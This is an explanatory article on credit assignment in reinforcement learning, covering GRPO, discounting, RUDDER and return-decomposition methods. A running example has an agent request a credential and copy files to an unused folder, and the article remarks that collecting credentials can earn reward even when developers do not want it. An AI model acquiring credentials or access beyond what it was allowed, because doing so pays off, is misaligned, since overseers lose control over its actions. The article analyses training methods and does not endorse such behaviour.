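# Hindsight credit assignment, return decomposition and counterfactual contribution methods in reinforcement learning

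## The problem of deciding which actions earned a delayed reward

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent acts in an environment, receives a numerical score called a reward, and adjusts its behaviour to make high rewards more likely. The reward often comes only after many actions. A board game may be won after two hundred moves, or an AI system may make sixty tool calls on a software task before the tests pass or fail. The learning algorithm then has to decide which of the earlier actions to strengthen, which is called the credit assignment problem. Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trace the problem to Marvin Minsky, who wrote in 1961 about the vast number of internal decisions behind each eventual success.

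A standard algorithm for training language-model agents gives every action in an episode the same credit. Return decomposition, hindsight credit assignment and counterfactual contribution analysis are meant to improve on this by estimating how much each action changed the outcome.

### States, policies and advantages

A state is the situation in which the agent makes a choice. For a language model, it is the prompt plus everything written or received so far. An action is the choice the agent makes, which may be a single token (a word or part of one) or a whole turn ending in a tool call. The agent's policy, π, gives the probability of each action in each state. An episode is one run from start to finish, and the return is the sum of rewards over the episode, or from a given step onward. If the only reward comes at the end, the return is the same from every step.

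Two expected returns matter for what follows. The value of a state, V(s), is the return the agent can expect from s if it follows its policy. The action value, Q(s, a), is the return it can expect if it takes action a in s and follows its policy afterwards. The difference between them is the advantage:

advantage of a in s = Q(s, a) − V(s)

An advantage of zero means that the action did no better and no worse than the policy's usual behaviour in that state.

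### REINFORCE and its baseline

Policy gradient methods learn directly from returns. After an episode, the algorithm changes the policy's parameters θ by

Δθ = α Σₜ cₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

The term ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) is the direction in parameter space that makes the action taken at step t more likely, and α is a step size. The update multiplies this direction by the credit, cₜ. Positive credit makes the action more likely, negative credit makes it less likely, and zero credit has no effect. Credit assignment methods differ in how they choose cₜ.

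*Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning* (Williams, 1992) describes the REINFORCE algorithms, which credit an action with the reward minus a baseline that does not depend on the action. Williams proved that with a uniform step size the average update follows the gradient of expected reward, even when a single reward arrives at the end of a long episode.

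Subtracting a baseline b does not change the average policy gradient. Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026) show in *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* that the baseline's average contribution in a state is b Σₐ ∇π(a | s), which is zero because the probabilities always sum to 1. Sutton, McAllester and colleagues (2000) note in *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* that the baseline can still substantially change the variance of the updates, and they recommend using the best available estimate of V(s). With that baseline, an action's average credit is its advantage.

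REINFORCE's gradient estimate is correct on average, but the method learns slowly. Williams found the episodic version especially slow and thought this unsurprising, because it works by "spreading credit or blame uniformly over all past times".

### GRPO gives every step the same credit

For some years the usual algorithm for training language models was proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which trains a second network, the critic, to estimate the value at each token. The critic is typically about as large as the model being trained, and it is hard to train well because the reward usually comes only at the last token. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which removes the critic. GRPO samples a group of answers to the same question and scores each one. It then subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score, divides by the group's standard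 deviation, and uses the result as the credit for every token in that answer.

Mishra and colleagues derive GRPO as a special case of REINFORCE and prove that, with a single final reward and no discounting, every token in an answer must receive the same credit. The algorithm compares whole answers with one another and has no way to compare the tokens within an answer. If an answer succeeds because of one correct step in the middle, the update strengthens the preamble and the filler as much as that step. Credit is also uniform across the turns of an agent's episode. *PBSD* (2026), a paper on search agents, calls this inadequate for long tasks because some turns contribute far more than others.

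Uniform credit can still work very well. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), GRPO with simple rule-based rewards for correctness and format raised a model's accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition from 15.6% to 77.9%. The run took 10,400 training steps of 512 answers each, more than five million in total, and a lot of misplaced credit averages out over that many samples.

Credit assignment is harder for language-model agents, whose episodes typically last from 10 to more than 100 turns, according to Zhang's (2026) survey of credit assignment for language models, *From Reasoning to Agentic*. In one software-engineering setup that the survey cites, agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. If every action in such an episode receives equal credit, a wrong tool call at turn 3 gets the same penalty as the dozens of correct actions after it, and choosing the right programming interface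 gets no more reward than formatting the output.

### Discounting is a guess about time

Discounting is an old way to make credit vary within an episode. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by a factor γ below 1, so the return from step t is rₜ₊₁ + γrₜ₊₂ + γ²rₜ₊₃ and so on. A reward delayed by 100 further steps counts for about 37% of its size with γ = 0.99 and about 0.003% with γ = 0.9.

Discounting keeps the sum of rewards finite in tasks that never end, but using it to assign credit amounts to guessing that recent actions matter more. In *Hindsight Credit Assignment*, Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues (2019) make this criticism of TD(λ), a related family of methods in which the credit from a reward fades with the time since the action. They accept that time is a reasonable proxy for cause and effect, but consider it a rule of thumb that learning could improve on.

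Crediting the most recent actions fails when the decisive action comes early. In a common test environment, the agent must pick up a key long before it reaches the door that the key opens. Pignatelli and colleagues warn that methods based on recency reinforce actions taken close to the goal, even if only an early action earned the reward.

### Useful acquisitions and incidental habits

Getting the key is an example of a useful acquisition, which is an early action that gains something, such as access, data or a tool, and so makes later reward more likely. "Useful" here means useful for earning reward. Developers may not want an agent that collects credentials, even if doing so helps it earn reward.

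An incidental habit is a repeated action that does not affect the reward but occurs in rewarded episodes. An agent might print a directory listing before every command, or save a second copy of each file. If the agent succeeds often, its successful episodes will contain many such actions, and a rule that strengthens every action in a successful episode will strengthen them too.

In *'Superstition' in the Pigeon* (1948), the psychologist B. F. Skinner described hungry pigeons that were given food at regular intervals regardless of what they did. Six of the eight birds developed a distinct ritual. One turned counter-clockwise about the cage, and another kept thrusting its head into an upper corner. Skinner proposed that the food accidentally reinforced whatever movement a bird happened to be making when it appeared. The bird then repeated that movement, and so was more likely to be making it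 when food appeared again. Staddon and Simmelhag repeated the experiment in *The "Superstition" Experiment* (1971) and arrived at a different account, and Timberlake and Lucas (1985) treated the two accounts as rival hypotheses. Although the explanation is disputed for pigeons, a learning algorithm can behave in the way Skinner described.

### An episode with one action that helps and one that does nothing

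Suppose an agent makes two choices. At step 1 it either requests a credential (A = 1) or does not (A = 0), each with probability 1/2. At step 2 it either copies some files to a folder nobody uses (H = 1) or does not (H = 0), each with probability 1/2 regardless of its first choice. The episode then ends with a reward of 1 or 0. The reward is 1 with probability 0.8 if the agent requested the credential and 0.2 if it did not, whether or not it copied the files.

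The request is a useful acquisition and the copying an incidental habit. Their advantages follow from the definitions. At the start, the expected return is

V = ½ × 0.8 + ½ × 0.2 = 0.5

Requesting the credential raises the value from 0.5 to 0.8, an advantage of +0.3, while not requesting it lowers the value to 0.2, an advantage of −0.3. The value then stays at 0.8 or 0.2 whether or not the agent copies the files at step 2, so both choices at that step have an advantage of 0. These figures are exact credit, computed from the true probabilities. In practice those probabilities are unknown, so a real algorithm has to use estimated credit from a learned model or a finite sample.

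Uniform credit is the return minus the mean of 0.5. (GRPO would also divide by the standard deviation, here 0.5, which doubles every figure and changes none of the comparisons.)

| Step 1 | Step 2 | Chance of reward | True advantage, step 1 | True advantage, step 2 | Uniform credit for both steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | Copies | 0.8 | +0.3 | 0 | +0.5 in a success, −0.5 in a failure |
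| Requests | Does not copy | 0.8 | +0.3 | 0 | +0.5 in a success, −0.5 in a failure |
| Does not request | Copies | 0.2 | −0.3 | 0 | +0.5 in a success, −0.5 in a failure |
| Does not request | Does not copy | 0.2 | −0.3 | 0 | +0.5 in a success, −0.5 in a failure |

In any success, then, the request and the copying both receive +0.5. If a simple policy has one adjustable parameter for each choice, the log-odds of acting, and the step size is 0.4, a single success in which the agent did both raises the probability of each from 0.5 to about 0.525. Discounting makes matters slightly worse because, with γ = 0.9, the request would get +0.45 in a success, while the copying, being more recent, would get +0.5.

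The errors cancel over many episodes. Episodes with a request succeed 80% of the time, so the average credit of a request is 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 0.5 = +0.3, which is its true advantage. Episodes with copying succeed half the time, so the average credit of copying is 0.

In episodes where the agent requested the credential, copying gets an average estimated advantage of +0.3. Mishra and colleagues would count that as a bias, because GRPO subtracts the value of the starting state (0.5) instead of the value of the current state (0.8). But not copying also gets +0.3 in those episodes, so the two contributions cancel in the average update and the bias does not affect the direction of learning.

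### How much noise remains

An algorithm has to estimate average credit from a batch of episodes. In each episode with copying, the credit of copying is +0.5 or −0.5 with equal probability, which is a standard deviation of 0.5. Over 16 such episodes, the average credit has a standard deviation of 0.5/√16 = 0.125. About 23% of the time, ten or more of the 16 episodes will succeed, giving copying an average credit of +0.125 or higher. An average of −0.125 or lower is just as likely. The request is easier to distinguish from noise, because its average credit over 16 episodes has a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.1, which puts the mean three standard deviations above zero.

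Sixteen is a realistic number, since the DeepSeek-R1 training run sampled 16 answers per question. If half the episodes in a group of 16 contain the copying and the group's average is the baseline, the standard deviation is again 0.125 before GRPO rescales it.

Longer episodes contain more useless actions, though the noise on each one does not grow. Given a hundred habits like this one, each appearing in 16 episodes, about 23 on average would earn +0.125 or more by luck. Zhang cites a 2025 study by Wang and colleagues in which agents trained with episode-level credit fell into repetitive behaviour, and attributes this to updates too noisy to separate productive actions from redundant ones. That is plausible, though a real training run has other possible causes that are absent from the two-step example.

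The noise also doesn't always average out over training, because the policy changes in response to it. Williams discusses an old two-action rule, linear reward-inaction, under which a reward of 1 makes the action just taken more likely and a reward of 0 changes nothing. The rule eventually settles on one action permanently, and there is always some chance that it settles on the worse one. In the copying example, where neither choice is worse, the probability of copying drifts with no preferred direction until the agent either always copies or never copies. From a starting probability of 1/2, both outcomes are equally likely, so half of such agents would acquire the habit permanently, much as Skinner supposed his pigeons had.

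A better baseline helps a little. If the algorithm knew the value at step 2 and subtracted it, copying would get +0.2 in a success and −0.8 in a failure after a request, and +0.8 and −0.2 without one. The average would still be zero, but the standard deviation would drop from 0.5 to 0.4, or to 0.1 when averaged over 16 episodes. Group-in-group policy optimisation (GiGPO), an extension of GRPO, approximates such a baseline without a critic by comparing actions that different episodes took from the same state. However, *Explicit Trajectory Diversity for RL-Based Post-Training of LLM Agents* (2026) explains that GiGPO adds this comparison to the episode-level credit and does not replace that credit. *Beyond Trajectory-Level Attribution* (2026) objects that the comparison still rests on the final outcome. In the example, that outcome is partly luck, since an agent with the credential fails one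 time in five whatever it copies.

With uniform credit, the only remaining way to reduce the noise is to collect more data, and cutting it from 0.125 to 0.0125 takes 1,600 episodes with copying instead of 16. A better method should give copying a credit of zero in each episode, or at least a much less noisy credit, while preserving the average credit of +0.3 for making the request and −0.3 for not making it. Giving every action zero credit would remove all the noise, but the agent would never learn to ask for the credential.

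## RUDDER: moving the final reward back to the steps that changed the forecast

In the two-step episode, a running forecast of the reward would start at 0.5, rise to 0.8 when the agent requested the credential, and stay at 0.8 while the agent copied the files. If the agent received each change in the forecast as a reward, it would immediately get +0.3 for the request and nothing for the copying, whether or not the episode succeeded.

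*RUDDER*, short for "return decomposition for delayed rewards" (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018), is a learning algorithm built on this idea. At each step, a neural network called the return predictor forecasts the final return from the episode so far, and the change from the previous forecast becomes the reward for that step.

"RUDDER: Return Decomposition for Delayed Rewards" illustrates the idea with someone who repairs and sells pocket watches and must decide whether repairing a particular brand is profitable. The seller knows the sale price but not the cost of the repair now or the delivery later. With a forecast of the brand's average delivery cost, the seller can add that cost to the repair bill immediately and then only needs to average the repair costs. The forecast also removes noise, because a model that detects bad weather can attribute a high delivery cost to the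 weather instead of the brand.

### Moving rewards without changing the best policy

Changing an agent's rewards can change what it learns to do. If a designer adds a reward for picking up keys, the agent may collect keys and never open the door. RUDDER moves reward from one step to another but does not change the episode's total reward.

Two decision processes are return-equivalent if they differ only in their rewards and every policy has the same expected return in both. A redistribution meets a stricter condition because it also preserves the expected return of each sequence of states and actions. It divides either the episode's actual return or the return expected for its states and actions among the steps, and the amounts given to each step are the redistributed rewards.

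Theorem 1 of the paper states that the original process and the redistributed one have the same optimal policies. A policy's expected return is the sum, over all episodes, of each episode's probability times its expected total reward. Redistribution changes neither the probabilities nor the totals, so every policy keeps its expected return.

The theorem doesn't determine where the reward should go. An even split among all steps satisfies it, and a later method called IRCR uses one, according to *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023). A scheme that gives 5 points for copying the files and subtracts 5 points at the end also satisfies it. Under that scheme, an agent that counts all later rewards would still learn correctly because the 5 points cancel, but an agent that counts only the current step's reward would learn to copy the files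 every time.

### The redistribution that leaves nothing to wait for

Arjona-Medina and colleagues assume finite episodes, no discounting, and a single reward at the end. They call a redistribution optimal if, after the agent acts and receives that step's reward, the expected sum of future rewards is zero. Under such a redistribution, the agent doesn't need to look ahead.

Theorem 2 says when this happens. For a given policy, a redistribution is optimal exactly when the expected reward for each step is the difference between two consecutive action values of the original task:

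E[Rₜ₊₁ | sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, sₜ, aₜ] = Q(sₜ, aₜ) − Q(sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁)

When no reward arrives along the way, the value of an action is the average of the action values that may follow it. From any step, the possible rises and falls in value at the next step therefore balance out, so the expected change is zero, as it is for every step after that.

In an ordinary Markov decision process, the reward depends only on the current state and action. RUDDER's redistributed reward also depends on the previous state and action, and Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove that in general no optimal redistribution can avoid such a dependence. They therefore use sequence-Markov decision processes, in which state transitions are still Markov but rewards may depend on earlier steps.

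According to Theorem 3, the learner can ignore this complication. Averaged over all the ways of arriving in state s, the expected redistributed reward for action a is

Q(s, a) − ψ(s)

where ψ(s) is the average action value of the step before, among episodes that reach s. The policy chooses its action from the current state alone, so the route by which the agent arrived carries no information about which action it will take. That makes ψ(s) the same for every action. It works like a baseline, and the advantage of each action is what it was in the original task. To learn which action is best, the algorithm only has to average the immediate redistributed reward for each one.

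Both results hold for one policy at a time. Taking a key is worth little to an agent that rarely walks to the door, and worth more once the agent has learned to, so the redistribution has to change as the policy improves. If the redistribution is not optimal, the immediate reward misses part of an action's effect, and Arjona-Medina and colleagues propose estimating that part separately and adding it back. They consider it difficult to prove that the whole procedure converges to an optimal policy, because learning may settle on a solution that is only locally stable.

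### Scores for the credential and the copied files

When the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, the expected return is the probability of success, and the optimal redistributed reward is the change in that probability. With exact action values, the two-step episode gets these rewards, which are the same whether or not the agent copies the files:

| Episode | Step 1 | Step 2 | Correction at the end | Total |
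|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests, succeeds | 0.8 | 0 | +0.2 | 1 |
| Requests, fails | 0.8 | 0 | −0.8 | 0 |
| Does not request, succeeds | 0.2 | 0 | +0.8 | 1 |
| Does not request, fails | 0.2 | 0 | −0.2 | 0 |

So when the agent requests the credential, copies the files and succeeds, the request receives 0.8, the copying receives 0, and the remaining 0.2, which is luck, comes at the end. The request receives 0.8 rather than 0.3 because the theory sets the value before the first action to zero. Subtracting the starting forecast of 0.5 gives the request's true advantage, +0.3.

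If the algorithm credits each step with its reward minus the average reward in that state, the request gets +0.3 in every episode and the copying gets 0, with no noise left in either figure. Even a failed episode strengthens the request, whereas uniform credit would weaken it by 0.5.

Much of this gain depends on ignoring the later rewards. If the algorithm instead adds up all the redistributed rewards from step 2 onward, as REINFORCE would, copying after a request gets 0 + 0.2 = +0.2 in a success and 0 − 0.8 = −0.8 in a failure. REINFORCE gives the same figures when it uses the value of the current state as its baseline, so the redistribution then has no advantage over that baseline.

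The credit each step gets also depends on where the correction goes. In some of their experiments, Arjona-Medina and colleagues spread it evenly over all steps. In the example, half of it would go to the copying, which would get +0.1 in a success after a request and −0.4 in a failure. The average is still zero, but the standard deviation is 0.2, compared with 0.5 for uniform credit. In a longer episode, luck would affect each step's credit less because the correction would be split among more steps.

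### The algorithm, from exploration to correction

The action values are unknown in practice, so RUDDER estimates them with a network, and the credit it assigns is also an estimate. The algorithm has three phases, and the details below come from the version for Atari video games.

The agent must first encounter a delayed reward. In the safe exploration phase, it avoids low-valued actions for part of an episode, because it often gets stuck where values are low. In the Atari version, it does this for one stretch of random length per sequence, picking at random among the actions whose rescaled probability exceeds a threshold. Two of the eight parallel copies of the agent explored this way, and their exploratory steps trained only the return predictor, not the policy.

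RUDDER then stores episodes with unexpected rewards, identified by large prediction errors, in a "lessons buffer". For Atari, the buffer held up to 128 stretches of play, each 512 steps long, and ranked them by both prediction error and how far their return was from the average. Training samples the stretches with large errors more often.

The third phase trains the return predictor and redistributes the reward. The predictor is a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which reads a sequence one step at a time and carries information forward in memory cells. At every step, it forecasts the return of the whole episode. In the Atari version, the error of the last forecast has the most weight in training, and the average error over all steps has a tenth of that weight. The smaller term helps the network update its forecast as soon as an important event happens. RUDDER then subtracts each forecast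 from the next to get the redistributed rewards.

The correction is the actual return minus the sum of the redistributed rewards. Adding it makes the redistributed rewards add up to the actual return, as Theorem 1 requires, even when the predictor is bad. But the correction mixes luck with the predictor's mistakes, and the two can't be separated early in training.

As a further safeguard, the Atari version takes a weighted average of two advantages, one computed from the original rewards and the other from the redistributed rewards. The weight on the redistributed version depends on the accuracy of the last forecast and falls to zero if that forecast misses the return by a fifth of the largest possible error. This protects the agent from inaccurate forecasts, but not from an accurate predictor that credits the wrong step.

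### Why RUDDER uses differences

Arjona-Medina and colleagues considered two other ways of dividing a forecast among the steps. Integrated gradients changes the input gradually from a neutral baseline to the real episode and adds up how strongly the output responds to each part. Layer-wise relevance propagation passes shares of the output back through the network's layers to the inputs.

Both methods use the whole episode to score each step, so the same action in the same situation can receive different rewards depending on what came later, which adds variance. The difference between two consecutive forecasts depends only on what has happened so far. It is also less sensitive to errors, because the two forecasts share almost all of the past and most of the uncertainty about the future. For example, if both are 0.1 too high, their difference is still correct.

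Arjona-Medina and colleagues had started the project four years earlier by trying, without success, to use an LSTM as an ordinary value function. On one of their test tasks, RUDDER solved the problem while the LSTM's forecasts were still too inaccurate to serve as a value function. Returns are hard to predict at the start of an episode and easier near the end. Training the network to reduce its errors near the end led it to store key early events, so its forecast changed at those events even though the predicted values were still inaccurate.

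### Explaining away

A return predictor can be accurate and still assign credit to the wrong step. In a task with a key and a door, the state has to include whether the agent holds the key, because this affects what the agent can do. A network can predict the reward from that one item in the last state without learning that picking up the key mattered. The forecast then jumps at the end of the episode, so the last action gets the credit. Arjona-Medina and colleagues call this the explaining away problem, because the later state makes the earlier action unnecessary for the prediction.

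To fix this, RUDDER feeds the network the differences between consecutive steps instead of the states themselves. The feature for holding the key is then non-zero only at the step where the agent picks it up. By the end of the episode, the input no longer shows that the agent has the key, so the network can predict the reward only if it stored the pick-up in memory when it happened. Storing the pick-up changes the forecast at that step, and RUDDER assigns that change to the pick-up as reward. In the credential example, the feature for holding the credential would likewise be non-zero only at step 1.

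The theory assumes that the differences are statistically independent, which is rarely true. For example, an agent can open the door only if it took the key earlier, so the network could learn to predict the reward from the door opening and give no weight to the pick-up. The penalty on inaccurate early forecasts discourages this problem, known as explaining away, but does not rule it out. In the Atari games, the network received the full current frame along with the pixel-by-pixel difference between two frames, so it could still use anything visible on the screen. Explaining away occurred in one of the games, Double Dunk.

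### Spurious rewards for useless actions

Incidental habits cause the opposite problem. The forecast should not change after a useless action, and any change becomes a spurious reward.

A feedforward network has no memory, so it predicts the expected return separately for each state and action. Its errors vary from one step to the next, and each variation becomes a reward. An LSTM changes its memory only if training has provided strong evidence that an event affects the return. By default it stores nothing, so the forecast doesn't change and the action gets no reward. Consecutive forecasts also use the same memory, so their errors tend to be similar and largely cancel.

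If each forecast has an error with a standard deviation of 0.05 and the errors are independent, the error in the difference between two forecasts has a standard deviation of about 0.07. If the errors have a correlation of 0.95, this falls to about 0.016, and the copying would get a reward close to zero in most episodes.

However, even an accurate forecast changes with whatever an action reveals about the outcome, including things the action did not cause. The lessons buffer can hold episodes from older versions of the policy, so incidental habits of those versions can affect the forecast. Suppose that in the example, the choice to copy comes before the choice to request. Half the stored episodes come from an old policy that copies 20% of the time and requests 20% of the time, and half come from a newer policy that does each 80% of the time. Within each policy, the two choices are independent.

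An episode that begins with copying probably comes from the newer policy, so a request is likely to follow. The best possible forecast therefore rises from 0.5 to about 0.61 when the agent copies the files, and copying gets +0.11 of credit even though it doesn't affect the reward. A later request for the credential then gets only +0.19. This problem doesn't arise if all the episodes come from the same policy, or if the network's input shows which policy produced each one. It also doesn't arise in the original order, because copying the files after the request reveals nothing more about the reward.

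### Three small tasks with long delays

Arjona-Medina and colleagues first tested RUDDER on three artificial tasks. They ran each method 100 times at each delay and measured how many episodes it needed to solve the task. The learners stored their action values in a table, and RUDDER added an LSTM without the lessons buffer or safe exploration. They compared RUDDER mainly with Monte Carlo learning, which averages the full returns that follow an action, and Q-learning, a temporal difference method that updates each action value using its estimate of the next one.

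In the first task, a bomb is set to explode at the end of the episode. The agent can walk to the bomb and defuse it before running away, or run away immediately. Each step towards the bomb gives a small negative reward and each step away a small positive one. Defusing the bomb brings a large reward at the end, but only half the time. Going to the bomb is still better on average, and RUDDER learned this faster than all the other methods at every delay. It is less clear how much the learned predictor contributed, since the main text describes an LSTM for all three tasks but the appendix describes the redistribution in this one as optimal.

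The second task, The Choice, resembles the credential example. Only the first action matters. It sends the agent down one of two branches, where the agent moves at random and collects amounts that are added up into a single reward at the end. These amounts cancel on average, apart from a bonus for the better first choice. An appendix table gives the average number of episodes needed. Its caption refers to the grid world of the bomb task, but the table appears in the description of The Choice and lists the three methods compared there.

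| Delay in steps | RUDDER | Monte Carlo | Q-learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3,520 | 10,921 | 66,141 |
| 20 | 3,814 | 22,911 | 171,572 |
| 35 | 3,850 | 50,464 | 383,422 |

At a delay of 35 steps, RUDDER was about 13 times as fast as Monte Carlo and 100 times as fast as Q-learning. Its learning time hardly changed with the delay. Monte Carlo is slow because its returns include all the random amounts collected after the first choice, while Q-learning has to pass the reward back through the intermediate steps. The version of Q-learning in the test used eligibility traces, which carry a reward back several steps at once but multiply it by 0.9 for each step, so only 2.5% of the signal remains after 35 steps.

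On The Choice, RUDDER's lead over Q-learning is very large and widens as the delay gets longer. Arjona-Medina and colleagues describe RUDDER's advantage as growing exponentially with the delay, but their table does not support that for this task. Q-learning's time grew by a factor of 2.6 when the delay went from 10 to 20 steps, and by 2.7 when it went from 20 to 40. With exponential growth, the second factor would have been nearly 7.

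The third task, Trace-Back, has 20 moves on a grid. Starting with up and then right loses 50 points immediately and earns 150 at the end, while any other start earns 50 points immediately and nothing later. The remaining 18 moves don't affect the return, so the task tests whether a method ignores useless actions. RUDDER needed about 1,100 episodes and Q-learning about 187,000. The best of the reward shaping methods, which add hand-designed or learned intermediate rewards to the original ones, needed about 36,000. The comparison did not include Monte Carlo, which can solve this task very fast, according to the appendix.

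Counting episodes also makes RUDDER look somewhat more efficient than it is, because it leaves out the time spent training the LSTM. This matters little when episodes are slow or costly to run, as they are for language-model agents that run software tests or call outside tools.

### Fifty-two Atari games

The larger experiment compared PPO with and without RUDDER on 52 Atari games. Each agent trained for 200 million frames, with three random seeds per game. The comparison was reasonably fair because both agents used safe exploration, and Arjona-Medina and colleagues tuned the settings for PPO alone, then used them unchanged for RUDDER.

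RUDDER had the higher final score in 29 games and PPO alone in 23. RUDDER learned faster on average in 32 games and PPO alone in 20. These results are weak because, if each game were a coin toss, a split at least as uneven as 29 to 23 would occur about half the time, and one at least as uneven as 32 to 20 about one time in eight.

The results are much better in four games that the researchers selected because high scores depend on learning from delayed rewards:

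| Game | PPO, final score | PPO with RUDDER, final score |
|---|---|---|
| Bowling | 56 | 192 |
| Solaris | 616 | 1,827 |
| Venture | 820 | 1,350 |
| Seaquest | 1,616 | 4,770 |

Three seeds and four selected games are not much evidence, but the pattern is what the theory predicts. Arjona-Medina and colleagues also looked at which actions received the reward. In Bowling, where points arrive only after a turn that can last more than 200 frames, RUDDER rewarded the actions that steered the ball towards the pins. In Venture, it rewarded entering a room with treasure. In Seaquest, where the player's submarine must surface for oxygen, it rewarded going up to refill. Refilling scores nothing at the time but allows the agent to keep scoring later.

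In other games, redistribution lowered the final score. In Hero it fell from 32,383 to 15,068, which Arjona-Medina and colleagues attribute to spurious rewards. In Q*bert it fell from 28,763 to 16,631 because the LSTM overfitted to the first levels. RUDDER also did not help in Montezuma's Revenge, where both agents had a final score of zero, since a return predictor has nothing to learn from until the agent finds a reward.

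Arjona-Medina and colleagues list spurious rewards and the LSTM's difficulty with very long sequences among RUDDER's limitations. They add that the method may not be worth the extra training time when rewards arrive promptly. Even for the Atari games, they trained the LSTM on 512-step segments rather than complete episodes, and passed error signals back through at most 128 steps within each segment. A language-model agent would usually stay within these limits with one forecast per turn, but not with one per token.

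## Return decomposition by regression, and its use on reasoning models

RUDDER needs a network that reads an episode in order and revises its forecast at the right moments. A simpler family of methods gives each step a number and adjusts these numbers until their sum over each episode matches the return.

Efroni, Merlis and Mannor (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback*, studied this approach for tasks where the agent gets one score per episode. One of their examples is a self-driving car, because scoring a whole drive is much cheaper than scoring every manoeuvre. The method looks for redistributed rewards r̂ that minimise the average, over all recorded episodes, of

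(R − Σₜ r̂(sₜ, aₜ))²

where R is the episode's return. Each redistributed reward depends only on the current state and action, whereas RUDDER's also depends on the step before. The method assumes that the return is at least roughly a sum of such rewards. If success requires both a username and a password, and neither is worth anything alone, separate numbers for the two cannot fit the returns unless the state records which one the agent already has.

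### Two actions that always occur together

The simplest regression for the credential example has a constant and one number for each action:

expected return = 0.2 + w₁A + w₂H

If the agent chooses independently whether to request the credential (A) and whether to copy the files (H), the only solution is w₁ = 0.6 and w₂ = 0, which is correct.

Suppose the agent copies the files in exactly those episodes where it requests the credential. The data then contain only two kinds of episode, one with both actions and an expected return of 0.8, and one with neither and an expected return of 0.2. Any two numbers for the actions that add up to 0.6 fit perfectly, including 0 for the request and 0.6 for the copying. More episodes of the same two kinds would not determine how to divide the 0.6 between the actions.

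The data determine only the sum of the two rewards, so the method needs another way to choose the split. Efroni and colleagues penalize the squared size of the rewards, and among pairs that add up to 0.6, the pair with the smallest sum of squares is 0.3 and 0.3. Half the credit therefore goes to the habit, and the agent would earn 0.3 for copying files even in an episode where it never asked for the credential. Efroni and colleagues prove a bound on the error of their estimates, but it is tight only for combinations of actions that the agent has often tried. Here it limits the error in the sum of the two rewards but barely constrains the error in their difference.

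One kind of exception is enough to determine both weights. If the agent sometimes requests the credential without copying the files, those episodes also return 0.8 on average, so w₁ must be 0.6 and w₂ must be 0. With more actions, the data must contain at least as many independent combinations of actions as there are numbers to fit.

Because the outcome is partly luck, one exceptional episode is not enough. The return has a standard deviation of 0.4 around its expected value, so if exceptions are rare, the standard error of each estimate is about 0.4/√m, where m is the number of exceptions. Reducing it to 0.1 takes about 16 exceptions. If one episode in a hundred is an exception, that requires about 1,600 episodes, nearly all of which contribute nothing to the comparison. The penalty also pulls the estimates towards an even split while exceptions are few. With a penalty weight of 1 and two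 exceptions, the estimates would average about 0.45 for the request and 0.15 for the copying.

RUDDER breaks the same tie by crediting whichever action comes first. An exact forecast rises to 0.8 at the request and doesn't change when the agent copies the files, because copying is certain to follow the request. If the agent copied the files first, the forecast would rise at that step, and the copying habit would get all the credit.

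A regression that assigns a separate number to every state-action pair has a different tie between equally good solutions. If the state at step 2 records whether the agent holds the credential, and the agent only sometimes copies, the expected return of 0.8 can be split between the request and whatever the agent does next. Copying and not copying get the same reward in that state, so the habit of copying gains no advantage. But the solution with the smallest sum of squared rewards gives only 0.53 to the request and the other 0.27 one step later. An agent that adds up later rewards will still learn correctly, but it has to wait for some of them, a delay that RUDDER's optimal redistribution was meant to avoid.

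### Even splits, random subsets and cut episodes

Gangwani, Zhou and Peng (2020), in *Learning Guidance Rewards with Trajectory-space Smoothing*, introduced IRCR (iterative relative credit refinement), which skips the regression and needs no extra network. It rescales returns to lie between 0 and 1, then gives each state-action pair the average return of the episodes that contain it. This amounts to splitting each return evenly among the steps, which Gangwani and colleagues consider natural when nothing is known about the task.

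If the two choices are independent, IRCR gives 0.8 for requesting, 0.2 for not requesting, and 0.5 for both copying and not copying, so copying gains nothing on average. If they always coincide and the state does not record the credential, copying gets the same 0.8 as requesting. Episodes where the choices differ help IRCR much less than they help regression. If these make up 10% of episodes, copying still averages 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74 and not copying 0.26, however many episodes the agent collects. With enough episodes, regression would reduce copying's share to nearly zero.

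Ordinary regression has to evaluate every step of an episode to compute one error, which is expensive for long episodes. Ren, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Long-Term Reward Redistribution via Randomized Return Decomposition*, avoid this by choosing K of the T steps at random, multiplying the sum of their rewards by T/K, and fitting the result to the return. They prove that the average loss equals the ordinary least-squares loss plus a penalty on how much the rewards vary within an episode:

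T² × (variance of r̂ within the episode) × (1/K)(1 − (K − 1)/(T − 1))

When K equals T, the penalty disappears and the method is ordinary regression. When K is 1, the best solution is the even split, which gives each step the average of R/T. Ren and colleagues used K = 64 for episodes of up to 1,000 steps, which makes the last factor about 1.5% of its value at K = 1.

They consider the penalty useful because the regression is ill-posed, with only one return for as many as a thousand steps. Smooth rewards are a reasonable guess for a running robot, because each stride contributes a little, but a bad guess when one action decides the outcome. In the credential example, the penalty favours assigning the same 0.3 to each of the tied actions.

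*Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* presents Diaster, which cuts each episode in two at a random point and trains a recurrent network to score the parts so that their scores add up to the return. The reward for a step is the score of the episode up to and including that step, minus the score up to the previous step. A second network averages these differences over the ways of reaching a state, so that the final reward depends only on the current state and action. Cutting the episode does not determine how to divide credit between actions that always occur together, because the network can give the first part any score as long as the second part's score makes up the rest of the return.

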